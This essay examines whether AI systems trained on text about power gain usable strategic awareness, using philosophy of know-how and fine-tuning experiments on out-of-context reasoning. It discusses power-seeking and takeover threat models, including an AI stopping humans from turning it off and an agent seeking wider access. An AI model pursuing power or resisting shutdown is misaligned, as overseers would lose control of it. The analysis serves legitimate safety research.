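# Whether knowledge of power and politics learned from text gives AI systems usable strategic awareness

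## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they know about the world from text, and a good deal of that text is about how people have won, kept and lost power. A current model can explain competently why Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC. His command in Gaul was running out, his enemies in Rome meant to prosecute him once he gave it up, and he judged that he had a better chance leading an army than standing trial. Suppose a company runs the same model as an agent, meaning that it acts through software tools in a loop and sees the result of each action. Its job is to correct errors in a customer database, but its login only lets it read the records, so it has to decide whether to ask for wider permissions. This is also a question about power, on a very small scale, because it involves what the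 agent could do with the access, who would have to approve it, and whether a clumsy request would make the next one harder. Whatever produced the good answer about Caesar may not play any part in this decision.

The question matters because of an argument about risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focused on AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and execute plans, and have what he called strategic awareness. A system with all three properties could work out that more power would help it achieve almost any objective, and could act on that conclusion. If training on text is enough to produce strategic awareness, developers have been producing some of it in every large model they train. Otherwise, a model's ability to write a fluent essay on coups is poor evidence that it is dangerous.

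### What strategic awareness means

Carlsmith calls a planning system strategically aware if it plans using internal models of how the world works that capture, "with reasonable accuracy", the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Power is, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, access, computing capacity and allies. He offers two test questions, which ask what would happen if the system had access to more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as humans can, and would use the same models to generate its plans.

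That last condition matters most. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans superbly but fails the definition because its models cover only the board. A language model of the kind current in 2021 might also fail, because even if it had sophisticated models of the world, Carlsmith wrote, it would have to use them in planning to qualify. In his sense, a system that writes an excellent business plan on request has not planned anything unless it chose that output to advance some objective of its own or of its task. Strategic awareness therefore requires action-guiding knowledge, which changes the actions a system takes and not only what it says when someone asks.

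Carlsmith adds that awareness comes in degrees. The database agent might understand that losing its login would end its task but not know that the person who approves requests had a bad experience with an over-privileged program last year. It is therefore more useful to ask which forms of power a system understands, in which settings, and how accurately, than to ask simply whether it is strategically aware. The comparison with humans is also loose, because a junior clerk and a prime minister's chief of staff would give very different answers to either test question.

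The definition also leaves open where the models come from, so learning them from text neither qualifies nor disqualifies a system. Carlsmith places no constraint on the algorithms a planner runs or on how it represents the world. He requires only that the system do the thing described or something "close enough to make no predictive difference". A system therefore counts if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner with an accurate picture of power. That picture could come from reading, from millions of rounds of trial and error, from programmers who wrote it in by hand, or from a mixture of these.

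The standard does rule out treating answers to the test questions as sufficient. Both questions have been in print since 2021, and people have published many answers to them. A model could repeat those answers and still behave, in an unfamiliar office with an unfamiliar approval process, as if it had never considered them. An observer who relied on the answers would then predict its behaviour badly, so by Carlsmith's standard the model would lack strategic awareness.

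### How a language model learns about power

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, and the process repeats across the corpus. Modern corpora run to trillions of tokens, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which credits this stage with teaching models the structure of language and broad knowledge of the world. Nobody marks the passages about power or separates the shrewd ones from the foolish ones, and the model learns from them whatever helps it predict the next token.

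The resulting model, called a base model, continues text. Given half of a senator's speech, it writes the other half. Developers then make it more useful through post-training. They train it on chosen examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an output or takes an action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The scores may reflect what human raters prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a variant that rewards correct answers directly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act.

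To turn a model into an agent, developers add software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and that feeds the result of each action back to it so that it can choose the next. The agent's login or permissions determine which actions it can take. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, being able to describe an action in text does not make an agent able to perform it. If the database agent has read-only access, for example, it can write a correct command to alter a record, but the command will have no effect.

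These later stages complicate the phrase "learned from text". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. When an agent in 2026 handles a request for permissions well, the skill may come from books, human ratings, or practice on scored tasks. Such practice favors skills like coding, because a program can check whether code runs but cannot easily check whether somebody handled a wary administrator wisely.

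Leading developers disclose little about their training data, so the best guide to what it contains about power is the few collections that researchers have publicly documented. Kandpal and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text. It includes House of Commons debates since 1918, 40 million pages of American court decisions and judges' opinions, federal regulations, and books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that has Machiavelli's *The Prince*, Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and the memoirs of Ulysses S. Grant. *Pile of Law* (2022) covers congressional hearings, speeches from the United Nations General Debate, and hundreds of thousands of contracts, which record what negotiators agreed. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) documents an older corpus that includes internal emails from the energy company Enron, which became public through an investigation of its accounting.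 The emails are unusual because their writers were exercising power and did not expect the public to read them.

Proportions are harder to find, but one large library gives an idea. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) used a small classifier to sort about a million volumes from Harvard's collection by subject. Language and literature came first with about 256,000 volumes, followed by law with 139,000. Three historical classes, one of which includes biography, had about 74,000 combined. Political science had 29,000, and military and naval science together had just under 13,000. No librarian has checked the labels volume by volume, and about 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920. Literature and law far outnumber manuals of strategy, and the institutions in these books are mostly those of the nineteenth century. The text closest to the database agent's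 predicament is probably in two more ordinary sources that Kandpal and colleagues also included, discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and two decades of chat logs from the Ubuntu software project. In such discussions, people ask one another for changes and get refused.

### Two short answers

On the optimistic view of what these systems can do, a model under enough pressure to predict well will come to represent what each side in a negotiation wants, what it could do instead, and what would happen if it walked away, because knowing these things helps predict how the negotiation will continue. Once the model represents them, it can use them for any purpose, including its own plans. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text would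 require a model of the world, and that language models seem to have very robust ones. Carlsmith had made the narrower point that training a system on large amounts of internet text would be a poor way to limit its understanding of its strategic situation.

Sutton disagreed with nearly all of this. He told Patel that to mimic what people say is "not really to build a model of the world". In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, but an agent learns what to do by acting and seeing what happens. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations from its own experience. The particular office where the database agent works, for example, isn't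 described in any library.

Sutton's objection applies most strongly to a model that has only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning gives a model some of the experience he asks for, in which it acts and sees what happens. An agent also observes the results of its actions while it works, even if its underlying network stays fixed. The optimistic answer has a gap too, because it lacks an account of how a model that represents what the negotiators want will come to use this knowledge when it is one of them. Most of the disagreement is about this step, which is easier to examine in parts.

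### The steps from text to effective action

For the database agent to handle its permissions problem well using what it learned from text, roughly five things have to happen.

1. A procedure that the model has read about becomes something it does. Books on negotiation explain how to justify a request. The agent has to write one, at a suitable moment, without a prompt that mentions negotiation.
2. The agent predicts the effects of its own acts. The corpus records what followed when other people asked for things, and the agent needs to know what would follow if it asked.
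3. It applies general knowledge to itself. That administrators distrust sweeping requests is useful only to an agent that recognises its own request as sweeping, which takes self-locating knowledge, the knowledge of which thing in the world one is and in what situation.
4. Its judgement becomes its choice. An agent can conclude in its written reasoning that it should ask for access to one table, and then ask for the whole database.
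5. It carries the choice out skilfully, among people who may be busy, suspicious or confused, and who answer back.

A system can fail at any one of these five steps while managing the rest. An agent that got each step right 90% of the time, if it had succeeded at the earlier ones, would complete all five only about 59% of the time. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the steps this way.

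Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes some of the same distinctions for the extreme case of an AI system that tries to take over the world. He points out that a language model may be able to produce effective plans even when its output in a given case does not come from weighing consequences. Its later behaviour also has to be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose, a condition that people fail when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then stay at home. The system needs strategic awareness when it searches through possible plans, because it has to know enough to recognise a route to power and its benefits. The search can still miss a plan that the system would have chosen if it had considered it, so accurate and relevant knowledge may go unused.

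An agent can take consequential actions without going through these steps. For example, it might copy a common phrasing for requesting access to a database and get the access without predicting anything. It would have gained a little power without strategic awareness. The company that owns the database might not notice that the agent lacked this awareness until circumstances changed and the phrasing stopped working.

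Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish task capability, such as scientific reasoning and technical execution, from strategic competence, the ability to act effectively where other agents respond, by anticipating their reactions, allocating resources, revising plans and adapting when the first attempt fails. They write an autonomous system's potential for consequential action as a function *g*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*) of its capability, autonomy, external access, persistence over time and strategic competence. They leave *g* unspecified and do not claim that every factor must be high, so the expression makes no predictions. It lists *S* separately from *C*, though they allow that the two can overlap. Repairing the faulty records takes task capability, while getting a reluctant administrator to grant the access, and noticing when to stop asking, takes strategic competence. A high score on a programming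 test is weak evidence of strategic competence.

Writers on AI risk do not always keep the two apart. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a system which outperforms the best humans at military, business and political strategy would be able to model power accurately in the real world, so that superintelligence implies strategic awareness. This is reasonable if "outperforms" means getting better results against capable opponents who adapt, across many settings, since it is hard to see how a system could keep beating generals and party managers while misjudging what power does. But if performance is measured by the quality of written analysis, the assumption takes all five steps for granted.

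## Whether knowing facts about power amounts to knowing how to use it

Suppose nine towns share a regional water board, and one of them wants the board to pay for a new pumping station. Approval takes five votes. The town uses an AI agent to write to the other eight. If someone asks the agent how to build a coalition, it recommends counting votes, finding out what each member wants, starting with the members who have least to lose, and offering members help on issues they care about more than the town does. This is declarative knowledge, meaning knowledge that can be stated. To win the vote, the agent also needs know-how, which is knowledge shown by doing something well. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether know-how is just a form of declarative knowledge, and their answers imply different tests for the agent.

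### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something means having the ability to do it, and that this is different in kind from knowing facts. He supported this with a regress argument. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson set out a version of the argument in 2001 before attacking it, and Noë (2005) quotes their version in *Against intellectualism*.

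1. Suppose that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case.
2. Then nobody can act on know-how without first contemplating a proposition, that is, bringing the relevant truth to mind.
3. Contemplating a proposition is itself an action, so it takes know-how too.
4. Using that know-how means contemplating a second proposition, which means contemplating a third, and so on without end.
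5. Nobody could finish the series, so nobody could ever act on know-how. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

The agent on the water board faces a version of this problem. It has learned that one should approach undecided members early. To use that rule, it has to judge from eight guarded replies which towns are undecided. If it had a second rule for reading guarded replies, it would have to judge how to apply that one too. At some point the agent has to apply a rule competently without consulting another. This seems true of machines as well as people. But that competence need not have anything to do with coalitions. If it is a general ability to follow written advice sensibly, a model that has it may need little more than the facts about power.

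Stanley and Williamson reject the argument at the third step. They say that people do some things without knowing how to do them, such as digesting food or winning a fair lottery, and that only actions of a kind people can perform intentionally require know-how. Someone who knows that there is a door in front of her can act on that knowledge without formulating it, and any contemplation that does occur may be as automatic as digestion, so the series stops at once. Noë replies that digestion is a process inside a person, whereas contemplating a proposition could be her own act even if it is unconscious. He does not defend Ryle's argument as it stands but thinks a related one works. To grasp a proposition, one has to grasp its concepts, and grasping a basic concept such as red probably consists in being disposed to apply it correctly, since further propositions about redness would not help.

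Retrieving a learned fact seems to be automatic in a language model, because it happens during ordinary computation and requires no separate decision. The regress argument is therefore weak evidence that a model's facts cannot guide its actions, though whether they do is still an open question.

### A way for oneself to do it

Stanley and Williamson treat know-how as a special case of knowing facts, a view philosophers call intellectualism. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. They add that one must hold this knowledge under a "practical mode of presentation". Pavese shows why they need the addition in *Skill in Epistemology II*, a survey of the debate. A learner stands at a pool while her instructor points to a swimmer and says that this is a way in which she could swim. The instructor is right and the learner believes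 her, so the learner now knows, of a particular way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. She would still sink, because she does not grasp this fact in the form that lets her act on it.

The agent could be in the learner's position. It might read the full correspondence that won another town a vote last year and correctly conclude that it could win a vote the same way, but still write letters that irritate everyone.

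Noë objects that the practical mode only restates Ryle's distinction in other terms. Ryle separated knowing how from knowing that, while Stanley and Williamson separate practical from non-practical ways of knowing that, and the learner has only the second kind in each case. He also finds their case for the practical mode, which relies on a comparison with first-person belief, circular. John can believe that a certain man's trousers are on fire without believing that his own are, even if he is that man. Both beliefs concern the same fact, so the difference must lie in how John grasps it. Noë accepts this about John, but he says that there is no independent reason to think the learner and the swimmer know the same fact, and that Stanley and Williamson need the practical mode to make that plausible.

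Pavese has tried to clarify the notion of a practical mode by comparing it with the operational meaning of a computer program, which is the steps a machine goes through when it runs the program. The difference between the learner and the swimmer would then be roughly the difference between a description of a sorting method and code that a given machine can execute. The comparison helps explain what a practical mode is, but it does not show that swimmers and learners know the same fact, so Noë's circularity objection still needs an answer.

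### What the agent would need, and how to check

On Ryle's view, and on Noë's, the agent knows how to build a coalition if it has the ability to build one. A fair test has to supply the conditions for using that ability. Stanley and Williamson cite a pianist who has lost her arms as someone who knows how to play but cannot. Noë answers that she has lost something more like her piano than her ability, at least at first. Similarly, if an agent isn't permitted to send messages, its failure to build a coalition wouldn't show that it doesn't know how. One success can also be luck, like a beginner's first strike at bowling, so testers would need to run the agent on many boards with different members, voting rules and grievances, and compare it with, for instance, an agent that sends every town the same polite letter.

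Intellectualism also requires the agent to know that some particular method is a way for the agent itself to build a coalition. Much of the advice in political memoirs concerns dinners, favours repaid over decades and personal loyalty, and a program that writes emails could use hardly any of it. Testers can check whether the agent's plans use only the means it has, but they cannot check separately whether it holds the knowledge in the practical mode of presentation, since the usual sign of that is being able to do the thing. An intellectualist would therefore run much the same trials as Ryle.

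Intellectualists could also ask whether the agent recognises what its actions have achieved. Pavese recounts an example in which someone can make a series of movements that happens to spell out a famous poem in semaphore. If he cannot recognise the movements as the poem, he does not know how to perform it in semaphore. An agent might likewise answer every letter warmly and end up with five votes without recognising that they make a majority. If testers told it that the fifth vote was secure and it kept making concessions to the remaining towns, they would have some reason to doubt that it knew it had a majority.

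Piccinini and Hetherington argue in *Knowing That as Knowing How* that knowing a fact is itself a kind of know-how, which includes knowing how to use a representation of the fact to guide action when needed. On this view, if the agent could recite that the eastern towns fear higher water rates but could never use this in dealing with them, it would not fully know that fact. Their account is about animals with brains, and their evidence comes from two types of experiment. In one, researchers remove an internal state, through a lesion or magnetic stimulation, and look for deficits in behaviour towards whatever the state represented. In the other, they induce the state and see whether behaviour changes.

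The same kind of experiment is possible on a neural network. Researchers could try to suppress whatever encodes the eastern towns' fear and see whether the agent makes them a different offer. This would show whether that knowledge guided the agent's actions, which a high success rate does not show. It is also the only one of these tests that directly addresses whether a model acts on the knowledge it can state.

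### Whether language models know anything

Some philosophers reject the assumption that a language model can know facts about power at all. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They class language models with these tools and say the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them.

They were replying to the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, who had divided the knowledge a model might have into two kinds. Instrumental knowledge is success at generating the right next piece of text in some domain of tasks. Worldly knowledge is the kind people have of real things and processes, and Yildirim and Paul suggested that a model might build it out of instrumental knowledge. In a lecture to neuroscientists, *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, Paul (2024)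 suggested that a language model realises a certain type of mind with its own type of knowledge, and asked how that knowledge relates to ordinary human knowledge.

Goddu and colleagues object to the word "instrumental". Psychologists usually reserve it for what people and other animals learn from how their own actions connect to results, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. A person who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light fall on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. In their view, no amount of prediction can supply the idea of making something happen.

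Like Sutton's objection, this one loses some force once a model has had reinforcement learning, because the model then learns from the scores its own outputs receive, much as the rat learns from food. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the score reflects the developers' purposes, whereas people learn by making differences that they themselves need and want to make as living beings. The remaining disagreement would be about whose needs the learning serves. That disagreement affects whether "know" is the right verb, but it matters much less to the other eight towns, whose votes may depend on what the agent writes. A map affects no one until a person uses it, so the comparison suits a model that only answers questions better than it suits an agent.

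### Whether a chatbot's knowledge drives its conduct

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that chatbots have knowledge in the loose sense that a book does, but denies that they use it. He says that if a system acts on its knowledge, different knowledge would in most cases produce different behaviour. He claims that chatbots have no mechanism for this, so the facts they report are "never the basis" for what they do in conversation.

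Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot recites the rules perfectly, including obscure ones, and plays fairly well, then without warning makes an illegal move. He says this happens because its statements of the rules come from passages about rules, while its moves come from records of games. For the same reason, a chatbot might report that some opening works best against a particular champion, then fail to play it against a user who claims to be that champion.

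Broersen supports the claim with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but record only legal games. The model would play legal chess and state the wrong rules, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. Broersen infers that the statements and the play are separate in an ordinary model too. They agree because the people who wrote the training texts connected them, not because one causes the other. Training on more text would make them agree more closely, but he thinks this would only hide the disconnect.

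If he is right, the agent's excellent advice about coalitions is no evidence of how it will treat the other towns. Its training texts may even contain the conflict he imagines. A politician's memoir can praise candour while giving a selective account of events, and a model could learn from it to recommend candour while giving selective accounts itself.

The thought experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Broersen draws. It shows that a model could learn to state rules that contradict how it plays, so stating the rules and following them can be separate abilities. They may still be connected in a model trained on texts where the rules and the play agree. Similarly, many native speakers hold false beliefs about the grammar of their language yet speak it correctly, but this doesn't show that their beliefs about train times have no effect on when they leave the house. An ordinary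 network might use some of the same internal states to state the rules and to choose moves, since that could help it predict both kinds of text. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The illegal moves show that the connection sometimes fails, but not that there is no connection.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to critics who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors without specifying the capacity they lack. Broersen avoids this problem by naming a mechanism he thinks models lack. But his evidence that it is missing rests on what next-token prediction guarantees, and training can produce more than its objective guarantees.

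His claim is weaker for models trained on the outcomes of tasks. He argues that reinforcement learning from human ratings widens the gap, because the model never receives the raters' reasons for penalising an answer. He also doubts, in a footnote, that developers could feasibly use a pretrained model as the starting policy for ordinary trial-and-error learning, but they now train models in much that way on mathematics and programming.

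Suppose a developer took Broersen's contradictory chess model, had it write down the relevant rules before each move, and rewarded it for making legal moves and winning games. Broersen concedes, in another footnote, that instructions in a prompt are declarative knowledge on which a chatbot's behaviour can be based. Text that the model has just written works much like a prompt, because the model reads it before producing the next word. If writing false rules led to illegal moves, the model would receive less reward. Training could then push it to write more accurate rules and follow them, which would create the connection that Broersen says more training cannot. But training might also produce a model that ignores the rules it writes and relies on the patterns of play it already had, because the reward depends only on the moves and would be the same in both cases.

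Outcome training can therefore connect knowledge to conduct, but it doesn't guarantee that connection. Broersen's claim that the disconnect is permanent is too strong. His doubts carry more weight for the water board than for chess, because developers have no easy way to score whether a coalition was worth what it took to form, or whether a snubbed town will retaliate next year. Researchers have measured how often current models judge correctly and then act otherwise, and the rate differs by task.

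### Good actions with bad explanations, and the reverse

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tried to measure know-how and knowing why separately, using technical tasks in which hardware and numbers determine success. In each round the model saw some measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result. He measured know-how by how often the change improved the outcome, and knowing why by how often the measurements moved as the hypothesis predicted. He ran the experiments around the turn of 2026, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5, and used GPT-5.2 as a check.

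In the first task, the model tuned how a compiler handled ten small benchmark programs. A compiler is software that turns source code into machine instructions. The model could see three rough indicators of what the processor was doing and choose among twelve changes. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its hypotheses were right only 41% of the time. On one benchmark, it tried to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed, so the gain came from something else.

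In the second task, the model adjusted the settings used to train a small image classifier and had direct access to the classifier's errors and other signs of how training was going. The pattern reversed, as the hypotheses held up 90% of the time but the changes helped 60% of the time. In one round, the model correctly traced unstable training to a switch of optimiser, the procedure that updates the network. It then limited the size of the updates, and the classifier's error on held-out data rose by half.

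The figures are uncertain. Chacón Sartori reports ten rounds for the second task and mentions no repetitions, so 60% and 90% may mean six and nine rounds out of ten. When he varied how many past rounds the model could see, its average rate of successful changes was 33% in one condition and 20% in another, far below the headline 72%. He acknowledges that two tasks can show only that such a reversal is possible, and that the tasks also differed in how many changes were available and how much reliable advice exists about them.

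He concludes that the models' actions do not follow from their explanations. The success rates alone cannot establish this. Limiting the size of updates is a standard response to unstable training, so in that round the action may well have followed from the diagnosis and failed. A false explanation does not rule out know-how either. Pavese describes studies of ball players who believe they watch the ball all the way into their hands, when their eyes actually jump ahead of it. They know how to catch even though they are wrong about how they do it. To find out whether a model acts on its diagnosis, an experimenter would have to change the diagnosis and see whether the action changes too.

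Coalition-building is more like the compiler task than the other one. The agent sees how each town voted but not why, and its training text is full of old advice that often works. It could therefore win votes and be wrong about why it won them, so its explanation of its success would be a poor test of how well it understands the board. Unlike compilers, though, towns change their behaviour when they notice a tactic, and an agent that has misread its own success may have trouble when its usual approach stops working.

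### What strategic awareness requires

Carlsmith judges strategic awareness by what an observer could predict, so much of the philosophical dispute doesn't affect whether an agent has it. Suppose the agent pursues the votes it lacks, abandons offers that fail, and looks for a sixth vote when the board raises its threshold to six. An observer will predict its behavior best by assuming it has an accurate picture of who can give the town what it wants. This holds even if Goddu and colleagues are right that the agent knows nothing, and whether or not it holds the picture under a practical mode of presentation.

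Such an agent could even be strategically aware without having the skill Ryle had in mind. For example, it might understand exactly which towns it needs and why, but still lose them by writing tactless letters.

The standard also makes some kinds of luck irrelevant. Pavese discusses a case in which someone repairs a light using a manual whose instructions happen to be correct, although its author meant to mislead. Philosophers disagree about whether the reader knows how to repair the light, but the light works. Advice about coalitions from an unreliable memoir could likewise win the agent five votes. An observer could not tell from those votes alone whether the advice holds on boards unlike the one in the memoir, and would need to know that to predict the agent's next campaign.

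## How descriptions in training text become behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model acts on what it has read by changing the training text and observing how the model then behaves. The result they should expect depends on what training rewards, and training on a letter written during a negotiation rewards something different from training on a sentence about how to negotiate.

### What it takes to predict a letter

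Suppose a training corpus includes, in order, a town's letters to the company that supplies its water. In one letter, the town mentions that another supplier has quoted a lower price. In a later one, it answers the company's final offer: "Having considered your terms, the council has decided to". The next word is probably "accept" or "decline". The model's loss on each word is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct word. A model that uses only the letter's formal style might give each verb 50%, for a loss of 1 bit either way. A model that also uses the earlier quote might give "decline" 90% and "accept" 10%. If towns in that position decline 90% of the time, its average loss is about 0.47 bits. Training strengthens whatever reduced the loss, so it favours a network that represents what the writer wants and what else the writer could do.

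Training a model to predict text also favours representing what the writer expects, even when the writer is wrong. A general who does not know that his left flank has collapsed will send confident orders to it. A model that predicted those orders from the true state of the battle would do worse than one that kept the general's beliefs separate from the facts. Similarly, a minister who expects to lose a vote offers concessions in a speech that a confident one would not.

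This pressure is limited because few words in a letter depend on the bargaining position, and an "unfortunately" in the previous sentence may predict "decline" as well as an understanding of the town's alternatives would. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) expected larger models to learn ever more detailed internal models of the outside world, but they did not measure this.

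A model can learn to predict written advice without learning to follow it. A memoir might say that the chairman gives way when members approach him one at a time. To predict that sentence, a model needs to know roughly what people say about chairmen, but approaching chairmen that way itself would not improve its prediction. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference as two training losses. The declarative loss is −log *p*(*s* | *c*), where *s* is an instruction and *c* is a context that points to it, such as the name of the task. The execution loss is −log *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*), where *x* is a particular case and *y* is the correct response to it. Reducing the first does not by itself reduce the second. If a model that has read the memoir starts to handle chairmen better, the rest of its training must have connected descriptions of behaviour with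 the behaviour.

### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues looked for that connection in GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of new documents describing seven invented chatbots. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark answers the name of a country with its international calling code. None of the documents included example replies from the chatbots. The researchers then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, such as one about the weather, and counted a German reply as a success for Pangolin. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Succeeding at this task requires out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt.

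When trained on 300 identical copies of each description, the model succeeded at most 6% of the time. The untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Replacing the copies with 300 different wordings raised the success rate to 17%. Examples of other chatbots at work helped only when the training text also included the rewordings. Famous episodes in political history probably appear in training text in many different wordings, because thousands of writers have retold them.

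The models learned to state a description much more easily than to follow it. Even the smallest learned to report what a chatbot does when the question was worded in an unfamiliar way, but they improved less at behaving that way themselves. Following a description was harder still when the prompt mentioned only the company that made Pangolin, because the model then had to connect a document about the company with another about the chatbot. The best model scored 9%. All these tasks were easy in one respect, since GPT-3 could already write German and only had to learn when to do so.

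In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews in Pangolin's name. They gave it up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 updates, a model that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time. A model that had read the same documents without the ones about Pangolin never found the bonus. The description led the first model to try German, and the reward reinforced it. That model then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. An agent that developers reward for results could pick up a political tactic in the same way, by trying one it had read about and being rewarded when it worked.

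Accounts of power often contradict one another, so it matters which ones a model follows. Berglund and colleagues also gave GPT-3 two invented news sources that disagreed about 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, further unattributed descriptions supported one source three times out of four. When asked about the other 20, the model gave that source's description 92% of the time. But the model only had to state the descriptions, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable source's descriptions were inconclusive.

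### Instructions and examples

Cook and colleagues tested longer procedures. They generated short computer programs with invented names that turn one whole number into another through loops, conditions and arithmetic. They first trained a model on the code of 100 programs, with 30 worked examples of each, and then on the code of 100 more programs without examples. They then asked it what the second 100 programs would return for particular numbers, without showing it the code again. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 37% of the time on average, up from zero before training. Either training stage alone produced little or no improvement.

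The paper's subtitle claims that an instruction is worth 100 examples. Reading one program's code worked about as well as studying up to 100 worked examples of that program, but both groups of models had already seen about 3,000 worked examples of other programs in the first stage. The comparison shows that a model can learn a new procedure from a description, without many worked examples of it, once it has had a lot of practice turning similar descriptions into actions.

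The researchers also reversed the order, so that the model read all the code first and then practised on half of the programs. This also worked, and reinforcement learning gave better results than copying worked solutions. Commercial developers follow roughly this order when they pretrain a model on descriptions of many subjects and later reward it on selected tasks. However, on ordinary programming problems, which the models already knew from pretraining, reading the code first gave no clear advantage over practice alone. Models also learned procedures better from code than from equivalent English, though the difference shrank in larger models. Advice about power is written in English and is far vaguer than a description of an arithmetic program.

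Instructions had an advantage when the examples were skewed. Cook and colleagues used examples that over-represented a few common letter shifts to teach ciphers to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and it did worse on the uncommon shifts. Its performance was more consistent when it learned from the cipher's code, and best when it learned from both code and examples. Histories also over-represent famous wars and successful coups, so a general rule stated in the text might partly correct this bias.

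All the models in these tests followed an instruction more reliably when it was in the prompt than when they had only read it in training. An agent can partly close this gap by recalling what it has read, writing it down and following it. Berglund and colleagues did not let their models do this, although the models could recall what they had read easily. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps. Success rates for immediate answers therefore probably understate what a model can do when it has time to reason, provided that it tries to recall the relevant passage.

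### A habit learned in fewer rounds

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model is easier to train into a habit it has read about. They taught GPT-4o facts about three chatbots, including one called Axolotl that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it for seven rounds on answers in which the share of such words rose from 30–40% to over 90%. None of these answers mentioned Axolotl. After four rounds, half the words in the model's own answers began with vowels. A GPT-4o that had not read the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach that level.

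The researchers propose that the model identifies which chatbot the examples fit and then uses what it has learned about that chatbot. The evidence for this is mixed. The model called itself Axolotl more often after the first two rounds, but then less and less, and by the sixth round it did so less often than before the training began, even though the habit was strong. The comparison model had no preliminary fine-tuning of any kind, so some of the advantage may have come from something other than the facts about Axolotl. Only one habit was suitable for the test, and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, showed no significant benefit.

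In a separate test, GPT-4o saw examples of a chatbot's answers and had to name the chatbot. It named Pangolin at least 84% of the time after seeing German answers, up from 49% with no examples. It could not do the same for the other two chatbots. How well a model recognises a situation from its signs seems to depend heavily on the situation.

### What changes inside the model

These effects could be shallower than they look. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what fine-tuning changed in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In one task, they trained it to choose either risky or safe options, without labelling the options, and then tested whether it could identify itself as risk-taking or cautious. In another, they trained it to predict the outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3*x* + 2, and then asked it to identify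 the function.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the network by training a small add-on and leaving the original unchanged, so they could see what the add-on contributed. It shifted the network's internal signals in almost the same direction whatever the text was about, from the training questions to a passage on the battle of Trafalgar. They then discarded the add-on and trained one fixed vector, a list of numbers added to the signals at a chosen point. On most tasks this worked as well or better. In the cautious model, the words closest to the shift included "cautious" and "lowering".

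Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a concept of caution, which many other parts of the network used, and that fine-tuning strengthened it. That would explain why a narrow lesson has broad effects, and it would mean that the model learned very little that was new. The Pangolin result fits this account well, since GPT-3 could already write German. A novel arithmetic program fits it less easily, although a fixed vector was enough for 3*x* + 2. Wang and colleagues did not test Berglund's chatbots or Cook's programs, and their tasks mostly ran in the other direction, from examples to a description.

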